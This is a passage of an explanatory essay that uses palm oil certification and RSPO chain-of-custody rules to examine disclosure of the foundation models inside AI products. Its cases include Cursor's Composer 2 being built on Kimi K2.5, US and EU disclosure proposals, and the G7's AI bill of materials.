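# What commodity certification teaches about disclosing the AI models inside products

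## Palm oil labels and the AI models inside products

A provenance label is a statement on a product about where it, or something in it, came from, such as "Grown in Malaysia" on a jar. Sellers use these labels because they know things about their goods that customers cannot find out themselves, and some customers care enough about those things to pay more or to avoid the product.

Software now raises the same problem. Many products generate their answers with a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and reused in many products. Often the company whose name is on the product did not train the model and does not tell customers who did. In 2026 governments and legislators proposed several rules that would make companies name the model. Nobody has much experience with such labels on software, but palm oil producers and buyers have worked with certification for about two decades.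 Certification is a third party's statement that a producer or product meets a written standard. Palm oil certification has existed long enough for researchers to measure what it changed and for critics to find out where it failed.

### What the buyer cannot find out

A shopper can judge the colour of a shirt before paying for it and the taste of a melon after the first bite. But customers have to take some qualities on trust even after using the product, such as whether a hen lived outdoors or whether a mechanic replaced a part that needed replacing. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named these credence qualities in 1973. A product that people buy largely for such a quality is a credence good.

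Palm oil from a plantation on freshly cleared rainforest melts, fries and tastes like palm oil from land that farmers have worked for fifty years. Mills press fruit from many farms together and refiners blend oil from many mills, so neither a biscuit maker nor the person who eats the biscuit can tell from the oil whether it was produced sustainably.

Someone using an AI coding assistant is in much the same position as someone buying palm oil. The answers come under the product's name. Long use gives hints about the underlying model, such as habits of phrasing or characteristic mistakes, but the company can train those away and instruct the model to introduce itself under the product's name. The comparison is imperfect because clearing a forest does not change the oil, while the choice of model affects every answer the customer gets. An expert with the right tools can sometimes identify the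 model, but an ordinary customer has to rely on what the seller says.

### The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil

The oil palm comes from West and Central Africa. Its fruit yields the world's most widely produced vegetable oil, which is used in food, cosmetics and biodiesel. Fruit production has grown more than thirtyfold in six decades. In *RSPO alone cannot make palm oil deforestation-free*, Qaim and Sibhatu link the rapid spread of plantations to tropical deforestation, greenhouse gas emissions, biodiversity loss and land conflicts.

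Those harms led to the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), the main voluntary certification body for palm oil. The World Wide Fund for Nature, an environmental charity, founded it in 2004 with several companies and other groups with a stake in the industry. According to RSPO's *Certified Sustainable Palm Oil Market Share Signals Potential for 40%* (2026), it now has 6,280 members in 103 countries and territories, including growers, processors and traders, manufacturers, retailers, banks and investors, and environmental and social campaign groups. The body that sets the standard therefore includes both companies that must meet it and campaigners who watch those companies.

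Under the standard, growers should keep new plantations off land with high conservation value, meaning land that matters for rare species or local people, and off land with a high carbon stock, such as dense forest. They should also improve the living conditions of farmers and workers, respect the rights of Indigenous communities, and improve yields.

An outside certification body inspects a palm oil mill and the plantations that supply it. If they pass, the mill may sell its oil as certified. Each company that then owns the oil, from the trader to the soap factory, keeps records so that the certified claims it sells match the certified goods it bought. These rules and records make up the chain of custody. The company whose brand is on the package may then print RSPO's trademark if it has a licence. The claim does not depend on a test of the oil itself at any stage.

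About a fifth of the world's palm oil is now certified. In August 2026, RSPO announced that 16.2 million tonnes of certified oil "were sold" in 2025, 20 percent of world supply. But RSPO's *ACOP 2025 reporting is approaching*, which summarizes members' reports for 2024, gives 16.2 million tonnes as certified production, 20.1 percent of the world total. Both documents are probably using the same figure, and production is the safer reading. The "potential for 40%" in the August headline is based on 31.4 million tonnes, which is the total production of RSPO members according to their reports, and only about half of that is certified.

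The certified share has not grown much. RSPO's *Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil Impacts Report 2014* (2014) already put it at 18 percent. Certified oil goes mostly to Europe and North America. Qaim and Sibhatu report that close to 90 percent of palm oil imports are certified in Germany and a few of its neighbours, while the share in China and India is small.

### How one company's model gets into another company's product

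A downstream company builds a product on a model it did not originally train. It can get the model in two basic ways, and the first is to rent it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. The downstream company's software forwards the user's question, usually with some instructions of its own, and shows the reply under the company's brand. The company pays by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Cursor, an American code editor with AI built in, rents models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output.

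A company can also run its own copy of a model instead of renting access to one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company backed by Alibaba and Tencent, released Kimi K2.5 this way in January 2026. *Kimi-K2.5*, the model's page on the public repository Hugging Face, lists the few commands needed to run it, including one that starts a server that accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API. A company can therefore replace a rented model with Kimi without changing the product's interface.

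A company that has the weights can also train the model further. The model it starts from is the base model, and the result is a derived model. Companies often combine renting and copying. For example, a hosting company can run open weights on its own machines and sell access through an API, as NVIDIA does with Kimi K2.5. According to *moonshotai/kimi-k2.5* (NVIDIA, 2026), NVIDIA's terms of service apply on top of Moonshot's licence. There may then be two or three companies between the people who trained the model and the person who types the question.

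### Composer 2

On 19 March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) described it as "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement over earlier versions to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means further training of an existing model on a large body of text or code, so a specialist could infer that Cursor had started from an existing model, but the post did not name it.

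Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn had found the name of the underlying model. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and shows what passes through. The outgoing request contained the identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere is the company behind Cursor, "k2p5" is evidently K2.5, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery instead, but a user who raised the matter on Cursor's forum linked to Fynn's post, which favours VentureBeat's version.

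The discovery took some luck. Fynn noted that Cursor had blocked this sort of interception in its previous model, and Cursor quickly blocked it again. Someone at Cursor had also chosen the identifier, and could have chosen a different one. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. If Cursor had done so, the intercepted request would have been useless as evidence.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, promptly confirmed the base model. In posts of 20 March quoted by Dataconomy (2026), he added that most of the computing behind the final model was Cursor's own and that Cursor was following the licence. Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor in a message that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the same day. The company wrote that it was proud to see Kimi provide the foundation and that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI, a hosting company,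 under an "authorized commercial partnership". Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, said it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and that Cursor would do better with its next model.

Cursor's research team published the missing details days after the launch, in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team had chosen a base model by its speed and cost in use and by internal tests of coding knowledge and of how well a model predicts Cursor's own code. It picked Kimi K2.5, trained it further on data that was mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning in close imitations of real Cursor sessions. So the company was willing to explain publicly and at length what it had left out of the announcement that most customers would read.

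Outsiders can only guess why Cursor left the name out. The Decoder suspects that the company did not want to admit it could not build its own frontier model. VentureBeat points to the same worry and adds that having a Chinese supplier was awkward when US-China relations were strained.

Kimi K2.5's licence already required some products to carry a label. Moonshot licenses the model under the MIT licence, a short and permissive standard text, modified by one clause. A company must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface" if its product has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million US dollars in monthly revenue, equivalent to 240 million dollars a year. The clause also covers derivative works, so further training does not release a company from it. The user on Cursor's forum quoted the clause in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* and asked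 why Cursor had not complied. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), the licence file for the sister model Kimi K2 Thinking, has the same wording and thresholds, with "Kimi K2" as the name to display.

Whether Cursor had to include this display is unsettled. It had somewhat more than a million daily users, according to a Bloomberg figure that The Decoder repeats, which is far below the user threshold. Its revenue could still have triggered the requirement, but the terms of the arrangement with Fireworks may have replaced the clause. VentureBeat thought Cursor may at first have fallen short of the attribution requirement. Moonshot, which had the right to complain as the licensor, called the use authorized. The clause protects Moonshot's claim to credit, and Moonshot can waive it. It gave customers no right to know which model was reading their code.

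Moonshot has since tightened its terms. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that large businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement before any commercial use of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The threshold is 20 million dollars over twelve months, one-twelfth of the threshold in the earlier licence.

In May, Cursor named the base model from the start. *Composer 2.5 is now live!* lists five new things, and "Built on Kimi K2.5" comes last, after an offer of extra usage. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, mentions the base model twice more. Neither the base model nor the standard price had changed. Cursor still chose how much to disclose, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the data for the additional training as undisclosed.

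### Ingredients, origins and conduct

"Built on Kimi K2.5" works like a line in an ingredient list. It names a component of the product, as a food label names palm oil, but gives no assessment of it. Its value depends on what the reader already knows or can look up. Most people will learn only the name, but a corporate buyer can use it to find the model's licence and published test results.

An origin label names a place or a producer, such as palm oil from Malaysia or a model from a Chinese developer. Readers tend to infer other things from origin, such as which laws the producer has to obey, and this can mislead them. Someone who worries about where her source code goes needs to know who runs the servers. According to Moonshot, Cursor used Moonshot's model for Composer 2 through Fireworks, so Moonshot did not run the servers.

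RSPO's trademark is another kind of label, a certificate of conduct. It is a claim that growers followed certain rules and that someone independent checked. A shopper cannot tell from the mark alone which plantation, or even which country, the oil came from. An AI equivalent would be a third party's statement that a developer had, for example, tested its model for dangerous abilities before release and met a published standard.

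Most of the 2026 proposals would only make companies name a component, and this limits the lessons from palm oil. RSPO's standard gives growers practices to change, but a company that has to print a model's name can comply and change nothing else, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. So the measured effect of certification on forests does not show how much a naming rule would achieve. If naming changes anyone's conduct, it will be because readers of the name switch products or ask harder questions, or because companies expect them to. The lessons that carry over most directly concern the shared problems of tracking a component through a chain of companies, checking claims about it, and dealing with false ones.

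Palm oil also differs in that growers want the label. RSPO certification can bring them higher prices and access to better markets, although Qaim and Sibhatu note that its costs sometimes cancel out the gain. Some model labels would instead be warnings that a government imposes, for instance on products with a model from a country it distrusts, and sellers would rather do without them. The typical offence would then be leaving off a required label rather than printing one that hasn't been earned. An inspector can look for unearned labels among the packages that carry them, but has to search all the unlabelled products to find a missing warning.

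A missing label also means different things under certification and under a mandatory warning. Only two percent of the roughly seven million smallholders who grow oil palm had RSPO certification in 2024, partly because it is expensive and requires formal land titles that many of them lack. The lack of an RSPO label is therefore poor evidence of bad conduct. When a warning is mandatory, its absence implies that there is nothing to declare.

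Naming the model inside a product could help or hurt the company selling it. VentureBeat concludes that companies currently gain by obscuring their base models, especially Chinese ones. The Decoder argues that Cursor should have advertised Kimi from the start, as proof that a company can compete with laboratories that spend billions by further training an open model. Moonshot wanted its name on large customers' screens and wrote that requirement into the licence.

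## What companies would have to disclose about embedded models

A government can try to embarrass companies into dropping their Chinese suppliers by making them disclose those suppliers. On 18 November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models on their websites. Three people told Reuters that officials at the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed the plan. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, which carries the Reuters report, the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

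The plan concerns embedded models, which are foundation models that run inside a product sold under another name. Reuters gave the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Some officials had wanted to go much further. In July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, and that the rise of Moonshot's newest Kimi model was reviving the effort. Opponents feared that a ban would lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that Washington could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Washington had imposed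 no such sanctions by mid-November, although the House Committee on Homeland Security notes that one developer, Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. A website notice would let companies keep using the models, and the pressure would come from customers, investors and journalists.

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used "only a limited number of China-origin models". It said these were all open-source and run through approved US-based providers that kept data and operations separate and protected. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes politicizing trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances", and that China would protect the lawful rights of its businesses.

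Airbnb's reply suggests how these notices might read if companies chose the wording. "Overwhelmingly" could refer to the number of models, the number of requests or the money spent, and these measures could differ considerably. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had already said in October 2025 that the company was relying on Qwen a lot. To tell readers anything new, a notice would have to say which product contains the model and what the model does there. The Reuters report doesn't mention any such requirement, or any way of catching a company that posts nothing. Officials would also have to define a Chinese model, which would be difficult. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes research by the network company Cisco on how a country-of-origin label can hide a model's upstream dependencies.

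When Reuters published its report, it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration or would ever go through formal rulemaking.

### What two House committees found

Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page investigation that gave much more detail about what these notices might cover. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had opened the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They added DoorDash, the food delivery platform, in July. That month the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) said the inquiry covered the models' provenance, the data and techniques behind them, and how companies were repackaging them for American customers. The House Select Committee on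 China wrote in the title of its announcement of the results, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), that "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models".

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Qwen on the servers of US service providers. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and that another model summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These figures are consistent with Airbnb's statement to Reuters, because nobody has published the total needed to calculate a share, but "a limited number" of models can evidently handle a large volume of work.

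DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation. DoorDash chose that threshold itself, and a lower one could have produced a longer list. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

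Those estimates matter for the website plan because a company that can swap models in an afternoon may well do so to avoid an awkward notice. The plan would then work even if no customer read the notice. But the replacement might cost more or perform worse. In the independent ranking that the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 pages of the House report and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law. According to IANS, the committees also accepted that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if a company runs the models on American servers. They worried more about dependence and the models' behaviour, citing researchers who found that some Chinese models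 wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive subjects. A guest who read only "this site uses a Chinese model" would probably worry first about her data.

Free models are also hard to trace because downloading one leaves no record of a sale, which palm oil's chain of custody relies on. IANS notes that spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely companies use the technology. The committees' one figure for the whole market was that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. But a download may lead to a test abandoned the same day or a product with millions of users. For Anysphere, the committees repeated the account of how Kimi was discovered inside Composer 2.

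Two of the chairmen's twelve recommendations concern provenance. One is an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, which would help buyers identify the models behind a product and trace their origins. The other is what Bot Mutiny calls "a model provenance standard". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes it as a standard for where models are sourced from, which could also mean a rule about acceptable suppliers. It seems more likely to be a standard for recording origin, because the report groups some recommendations under "Know What Is Running" and the chairmen propose bans separately, for federal systems and for high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

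In the foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen justify disclosure by recalling that American carriers kept buying cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. A model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower, because someone can download it once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The bill of materials is meant mainly to tell buyers, and presumably officials, rather than the public, what they would have to remove. Like the other eleven recommendations, it binds nobody until Congress or an agency acts on it.

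### The origin fields in the G7 bill of materials

The chairmen could start from the minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries, including CISA in the United States, wrote them with the European Commission. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used piece of code, security staff can already search ordinary SBOMs to see which of their systems contain it. An SBOM for AI extends these records to models and datasets.

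The minimum elements are voluntary, and the working group says they create no requirements, standards or legislation. Companies that develop or deploy AI systems would write the records, and organizations that have to keep those systems secure would use them. The group does not propose publishing the records.

The fifty elements fall into seven groups. Most cover topics such as file formats, training data and encryption, but a few directly concern where a model came from.

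The entry for system components lists the product's software, including databases and any AI models, so a company would disclose there that its product contains a model. If the product sends requests to a model on someone else's servers, the API also belongs in an entry on data flow.

Each model then has its own entries. The model producer is its "originator or manufacturer", and the field should allow several names because one company may have done the initial training and another the fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. Under the group's guidance, producers "can be defined as" companies involved in any of these stages. A company that had fine-tuned someone else's model could use that loose wording to list only itself.

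A model's ancestry, or lineage, goes in the model description with its capabilities and known limitations, not in a separate field. The group suggests including any earlier model that the developer fine-tuned or used for distillation, as well as known derivatives. A record for Composer 2 would have listed "Kimi K2.5" here. Another entry, the dependency relationship, contains some of the same information in a form that software can turn into a diagram. It records that one component includes another or is "largely derived" from another, though the group doesn't define "largely".

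A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone who runs the same calculation on an identical file gets the same string, but changing a single number in the file produces a completely different one. If the hash of the model file in a product matches the hash of a published open model, the two files are the same. Hashes can't show whether one model was derived from another, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. A company that rents a model has no file to hash, so the record should list the hash as "unknown".

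The last of these entries is a digital signature by the record's author, who may not be the maker of the model or the product. A reader can use it to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer told the truth.

### A record for an invented product

Suppose that a company called Norwick Software sells ReplyDesk, a chat assistant that hotels put on their websites under their own names. Norwick made the main model by fine-tuning Osprey-32B, an open-weight model from Osprey Lab, a Chinese developer. It also rents a small American model, Tern Mini, to detect which language a guest is writing in. All the names are invented. A shortened record, with the main entries on origin, might look like this:

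| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author | Norwick Software |
| System name and producer | ReplyDesk; Norwick Software |
| System components | Norwick-Chat 2 (model); Tern Mini (model); hotel booking database |
| System data flow | Guest's message to Tern Mini through Tern AI's API; then to Norwick-Chat 2 on US servers; reply to guest |
| Model 1: name | Norwick-Chat 2 |
| Model 1: producer | Osprey Lab (initial training); Norwick Software (fine-tuning) |
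| Model 1: description | Answers hotel guests' questions; weak on legal and medical matters. Lineage: fine-tuned from Osprey-32B |
| Model 1: hash value and algorithm | 9c41d0…77e2; SHA-256 |
| Model 2: name and producer | Tern Mini; Tern AI |
| Model 2: description | Detects language. Lineage: not supplied by producer |
| Model 2: hash value | Unknown |
| SBOM dependency relationship | ReplyDesk includes Norwick-Chat 2; Norwick-Chat 2 is largely derived from Osprey-32B |
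| SBOM timestamp | 1 December 2026 |
| SBOM author signature | Digital signature of Norwick Software |

With this information, a hotel's purchasing manager could look up Osprey-32B's licence and test results, and if someone later discovered a weakness in the model, she would know that ReplyDesk might have inherited it. She would still have to find out elsewhere that Osprey Lab is Chinese, because none of the fifty elements records a country. The House committees would need to add a country element if they wanted to use a bill of materials to sort models by nationality.

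Norwick could also have left Osprey out by naming itself as the only producer and describing the model as "a language model adapted for customer service". The signature would still have been valid, and the hash would have matched no published model, just as it does in the honest version. Unlike RSPO certification, the G7's elements include no outside inspection, so the buyer must rely on Norwick's account of the lineage unless she can test the model.

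The record goes out of date as soon as Norwick changes models. The G7's elements include version numbers and timestamps for this reason, but somebody has to update them. Even if Norwick is honest and diligent, it can record only what Tern AI chooses to tell it about Tern Mini.

### Documents about the model

The European Union's AI Act deals with that last problem. Under Article 53, the maker of a general-purpose AI model (roughly what other sources call a foundation model) must prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. It should let them understand what the model can and cannot do, and help them meet their own obligations under the Act. The minimum contents, listed in an annex, include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, licence, technical requirements for integration, and the type and provenance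 of its training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers that don't comply.

So Tern AI, if it sold in Europe, would have to send Norwick a fairly full description of Tern Mini. The annex doesn't specifically require the developer to say which earlier model it started from, although the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a documentation form with a line for this. Makers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform downstream companies unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act. The exemption has some logic, since anybody can download and examine such a model, but a downstream company can't tell from the weights alone what went into the training.

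The downstream company also doesn't have to pass this information on to the public. For products in the Act's high-risk class, such as software for screening job applicants, the technical file has to cover the use of other companies' pre-trained systems, but that file is for regulators. The Act requires a company to tell people they are dealing with an AI system if this isn't obvious, but not to name the model.

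The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the maker of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor said that most of the computing behind Composer 2 was its own, which would put it well above that threshold. Cursor would then owe documentation to any company that built Composer 2 into a product, but the main company doing that is Cursor itself.

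American proposals of this type would make more of the information public. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in December 2023. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would have written rules on what providers of widely used foundation models must disclose about the models' training data, limitations and test performance. The disclosures were meant to help people judge a model's reliability and bias, and to help copyright holders find out whether developers had trained on their work. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Any later version will also lapse unless it passes by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends.

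The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has proposed a shorter disclosure called Model Facts, based on the nutrition table on packaged food. A developer would state basic facts such as who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, what it is for and which licence applies. The proposal has no legal force. The firm offered it as part of a single federal approach to AI, which it prefers to separate state laws. It has invested in many AI companies, including Anysphere, so it has an interest in keeping the list short, but a short list is also more likely to be read.

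A nutrition table is printed on the packet the shopper is holding, but Model Facts would be attached to the model, which the customer may never have heard of. A hotel guest could find an excellent fact sheet for Osprey-32B online without knowing that it described the assistant on her screen. Similarly, a complete analysis of palm oil doesn't help someone whose biscuits list only "vegetable oil".

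### Tags on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has considered starting from the product instead. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices authorized for sale has well over a thousand entries. In July 2025 the agency said it would explore ways to identify and tag devices on the list that contain foundation models, including the large language models behind chatbots. The tags could make it easier for doctors and patients to see when a device contains one.

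The FDA has more leverage than most readers of a bill of materials, because a manufacturer that needs its authorization has to answer questions about the device's software. The agency, not the manufacturer, would also attach the tag. However, the FDA said only that it intends to explore the idea, and the tag it described would indicate that a device contains a foundation model without necessarily naming the model or its maker.

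### What a hotel guest would learn

The proposals are easier to compare from the customer's side with an example. A guest opens a hotel's website and asks ReplyDesk, the invented assistant, about late checkout.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the guest would learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| US website notice | Plan that officials had discussed by November; no formal rule reported | Possibly that a company involved uses a Chinese model |
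| House committees' provenance standard and AI bill of materials | Recommendations | Nothing directly; the hotel could learn its name and origin |
| G7 minimum elements | Published; voluntary | Nothing, unless Norwick or the hotel publishes the record |
| EU AI Act documentation | Binding on model makers, with an exemption for many open models | Nothing; a separate rule covers telling her that she is using AI |
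| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Not law; the 2023 bill lapsed | Facts about Osprey-32B, if the rules covered it and she knew to look |
| Model Facts | Proposal by an investor | The same, with less detail |
| FDA tag | Intention announced in July 2025 | Nothing, since ReplyDesk isn't a medical device |

The public would learn something about what is inside a product only from the website notice and the FDA tag, and each might disclose only one fact. Businesses would pass to one another the records that could show which model answered the guest and what its developer made it from.

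The website notice may depend on those records anyway. The guest would probably not see a notice on Norwick's website, the natural place for it, because the guest is on the hotel's site and has probably never heard of Norwick. If the duty fell on the hotel too, the hotel would have to ask Norwick what ReplyDesk contains, and Norwick would have to ask Tern AI about Tern Mini. Reuters's example doesn't have this problem because Airbnb runs its own assistant and knows which models are in it, but many smaller companies buy the whole assistant from someone else.

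## How a claim of origin survives mixing and modification

If a hotel asks Norwick what ReplyDesk contains, Norwick can at least list the models. A refinery often can't do the same for its palm oil, because it has mixed oil from many mills in one tank and nobody can separate it again. RSPO's chain of custody still lets sellers make a claim about that oil. Developers also mix and modify models, for instance by training them further or by training one on another's answers. Anyone who writes a rule about Chinese models has to decide how much of the original model must remain for its name to apply.

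### The four chain-of-custody models

Preferred by Nature's *RSPO Supply Chain Info sheet* (2024) describes four ways to source certified palm oil. Identity-preserved oil comes from one identifiable certified source, and everyone who handles it keeps it apart from ordinary oil. Segregated oil comes from several certified sources, which companies may mix with each other but not with ordinary oil. Under mass balance, companies may mix certified and ordinary oil, but they may sell as certified only as much oil as they bought as certified. Under book and claim, a manufacturer uses ordinary oil and separately buys one credit from certified producers for each tonne.

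Each of the four has its own consumer claim, which RSPO has approved in advance. In outline, they are:

| Chain-of-custody model | What the buyer physically gets | What the package may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Certified oil from one known source | "Certified": the product contains certified sustainable palm oil |
| Segregated | Certified oil from several sources | The same |
| Mass balance | A blend of certified and ordinary oil | "Mixed": the product contributes to the production of certified oil |
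| Book and claim | Ordinary oil | "Credits": the company supports the production of certified oil |

A shopper could easily miss the change from "contains" to "contributes to". The distinction was even less clear in the claims rules of RSPO (2011), since replaced, which defined "RSPO-certified palm products" to include mass-balance goods as well as segregated and identity-preserved ones.

A company that mixes its supplies has to use the weaker claim. LOTTE Wedel, a Polish chocolate maker, buys both segregated and mass-balance oil. According to its audit report, it may keep the segregated claim for goods it only trades, but has to use the mass-balance claim for the chocolate it makes.

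RSPO's August 2026 announcement doesn't break down the 16.2 million tonnes of certified oil by the four models. *Share of sustainable palm oil rises to 83.5 percent*, in Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, gives a recent breakdown for the Netherlands. The Dutch food industry processed about 435,000 tonnes of palm oil in 2024, of which 363,000 were certified. Segregated oil made up 81 percent of the certified volume and credits 1 percent, which leaves about 18 percent, or 65,000 tonnes, most of it mass balance. The Netherlands is one of the markets most committed to certified oil, so the segregated share is probably much lower elsewhere.

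### A hundred tonnes in a thousand

Suppose a refinery buys 100 tonnes of certified oil and 900 tonnes of ordinary oil and mixes them in one tank. Under mass balance, it may sell 100 tonnes of the mixture as certified. If it sells 60 of those tonnes to a soap maker and 40 to a biscuit maker, its certified balance falls to zero, and it must sell the other 900 tonnes as ordinary oil.

If the oil is well mixed, a tenth of every tonne came from certified plantations, so the soap maker's 60 tonnes contain about 6 tonnes of certified oil. Only about 10 of the 100 tonnes sold as certified came from certified plantations. The other 90 or so tonnes of certified oil go to customers who didn't ask for it. But certified growers did produce 100 tonnes, and the refinery can't sell more than that as certified.

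RSPO could have chosen a more literal label. Proforest's *RSPO Discussion Paper 1* (2005), written while RSPO was designing the system, lists "percentage based claims" among the options. Under such a rule, the refinery could sell all 1,000 tonnes as ten percent certified. That would describe the oil accurately, but few soap makers would pay extra for it.

RSPO's *Supply Chain Intro* calls mass balance "the meeting point between traceability and market access". The main argument for it is that it costs less than segregation. Companies that sell segregated oil have to keep it apart from other oil in shipping, storage and processing, as RSPO's *Segregated and Identity Preserved Supply Chain Models* explains. The refinery in the example would need separate tanks and pipes, or a thorough cleaning between batches, for a tenth of its business, and might well decide not to buy certified oil at all.

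Smallholders have the most to gain from this access. Palm fruit spoils quickly, so a farmer usually sells to a nearby mill or dealer. A mill can't run a separate line for the few certified farmers among its suppliers. With book and claim, those farmers can sell credits directly to a manufacturer on another continent while their fruit goes into the ordinary supply. Independent smallholders earned 7.9 million US dollars from credits in 2025, according to RSPO.

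The income depends on buyers accepting a certificate that doesn't travel with the oil. In Eco-Business' *SD Guthrie chief calls out ‘no palm oil’ hypocrisy*, RSPO's chief executive, Joseph D'Cruz, complains that the European Union's deforestation law has dampened demand for smallholder credits. The law requires importers to trace their goods to the plots where farmers grew them, and a credit doesn't help them do this. RSPO has a grant to work on gaps in tracing independent smallholders' fruit, according to Ingredients Network's *RSPO prepares for next stage of sustainable palm*.

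Critics object that customers don't get what they think they are paying for. *RSPO palm oil supply chain models*, a page by the Australian retailer Biome, calls it alarming that companies can mix uncertified oil into certified oil and sell the result as "sustainable". It also quotes a campaign group's complaint that credits are a very cheap way for brands to get an RSPO-endorsed claim while the oil is neither certified nor sustainable.

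The critics are right about the oil, but whether this matters depends on what the customer wants. Her money supports a certified tonne somewhere, so mass balance works if she wants more growers to follow RSPO's rules. It can't assure her that the oil she eats didn't come from a cleared forest, and the word "Mixed" is a poor warning of that.

People who worry about embedded models mostly care about what is in the product. A bank that fears insecure code from a Chinese model gains nothing if its supplier uses an American model for some other customer. Airbnb's assurance that it relies overwhelmingly on American models resembles a mass-balance claim. It may be true of the company's total use, but a guest can't use it to tell which model answered her.

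### What passes from one model to another

Mass balance works because a refinery can sell each tonne only once. If a company downloads Kimi K2.5, Moonshot still has the whole model, and the company can put copies into a thousand products, so a rule against selling more Kimi than one has acquired would limit nothing. Developers can still count some things that pass from one model to another, but which things depends on how they combine the models.

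A developer fine-tunes a base model by training it further on examples of a particular task. In a common low-cost version, she leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and trains a small file of extra parameters, called an adapter, that runs alongside it. The base model stays as intact as identity-preserved oil, and its hash still matches the published one. She can also remove the adapter to get the original model back, whereas a refinery can't recover the original oil from a blend. If she adjusts the base model's own parameters instead, all of them still count as inherited, however much she changed them.

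Continued pretraining has the same problem on a larger scale. Cursor used the 1.04 trillion parameters of Kimi K2.5 as the starting values for Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it then updated all of them during reinforcement learning. Almost all of Composer 2's parameters descend from Kimi's, but the share whose values are unchanged could be much lower. Neither figure would show how much of Composer 2's skill came from Kimi.

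**Merging.** A developer can average the parameters of two models that have the same structure, which looks more like blending oil. If she gives model A a weight of 60 percent and model B 40 percent, each parameter in the merged model is

M = 0.6A + 0.4B.

A label could state those percentages accurately. However, people usually merge models that they or others fine-tuned from a common base. If A is the base plus a change *a*, and B is the same base plus a change *b*, then

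M = base + 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*.

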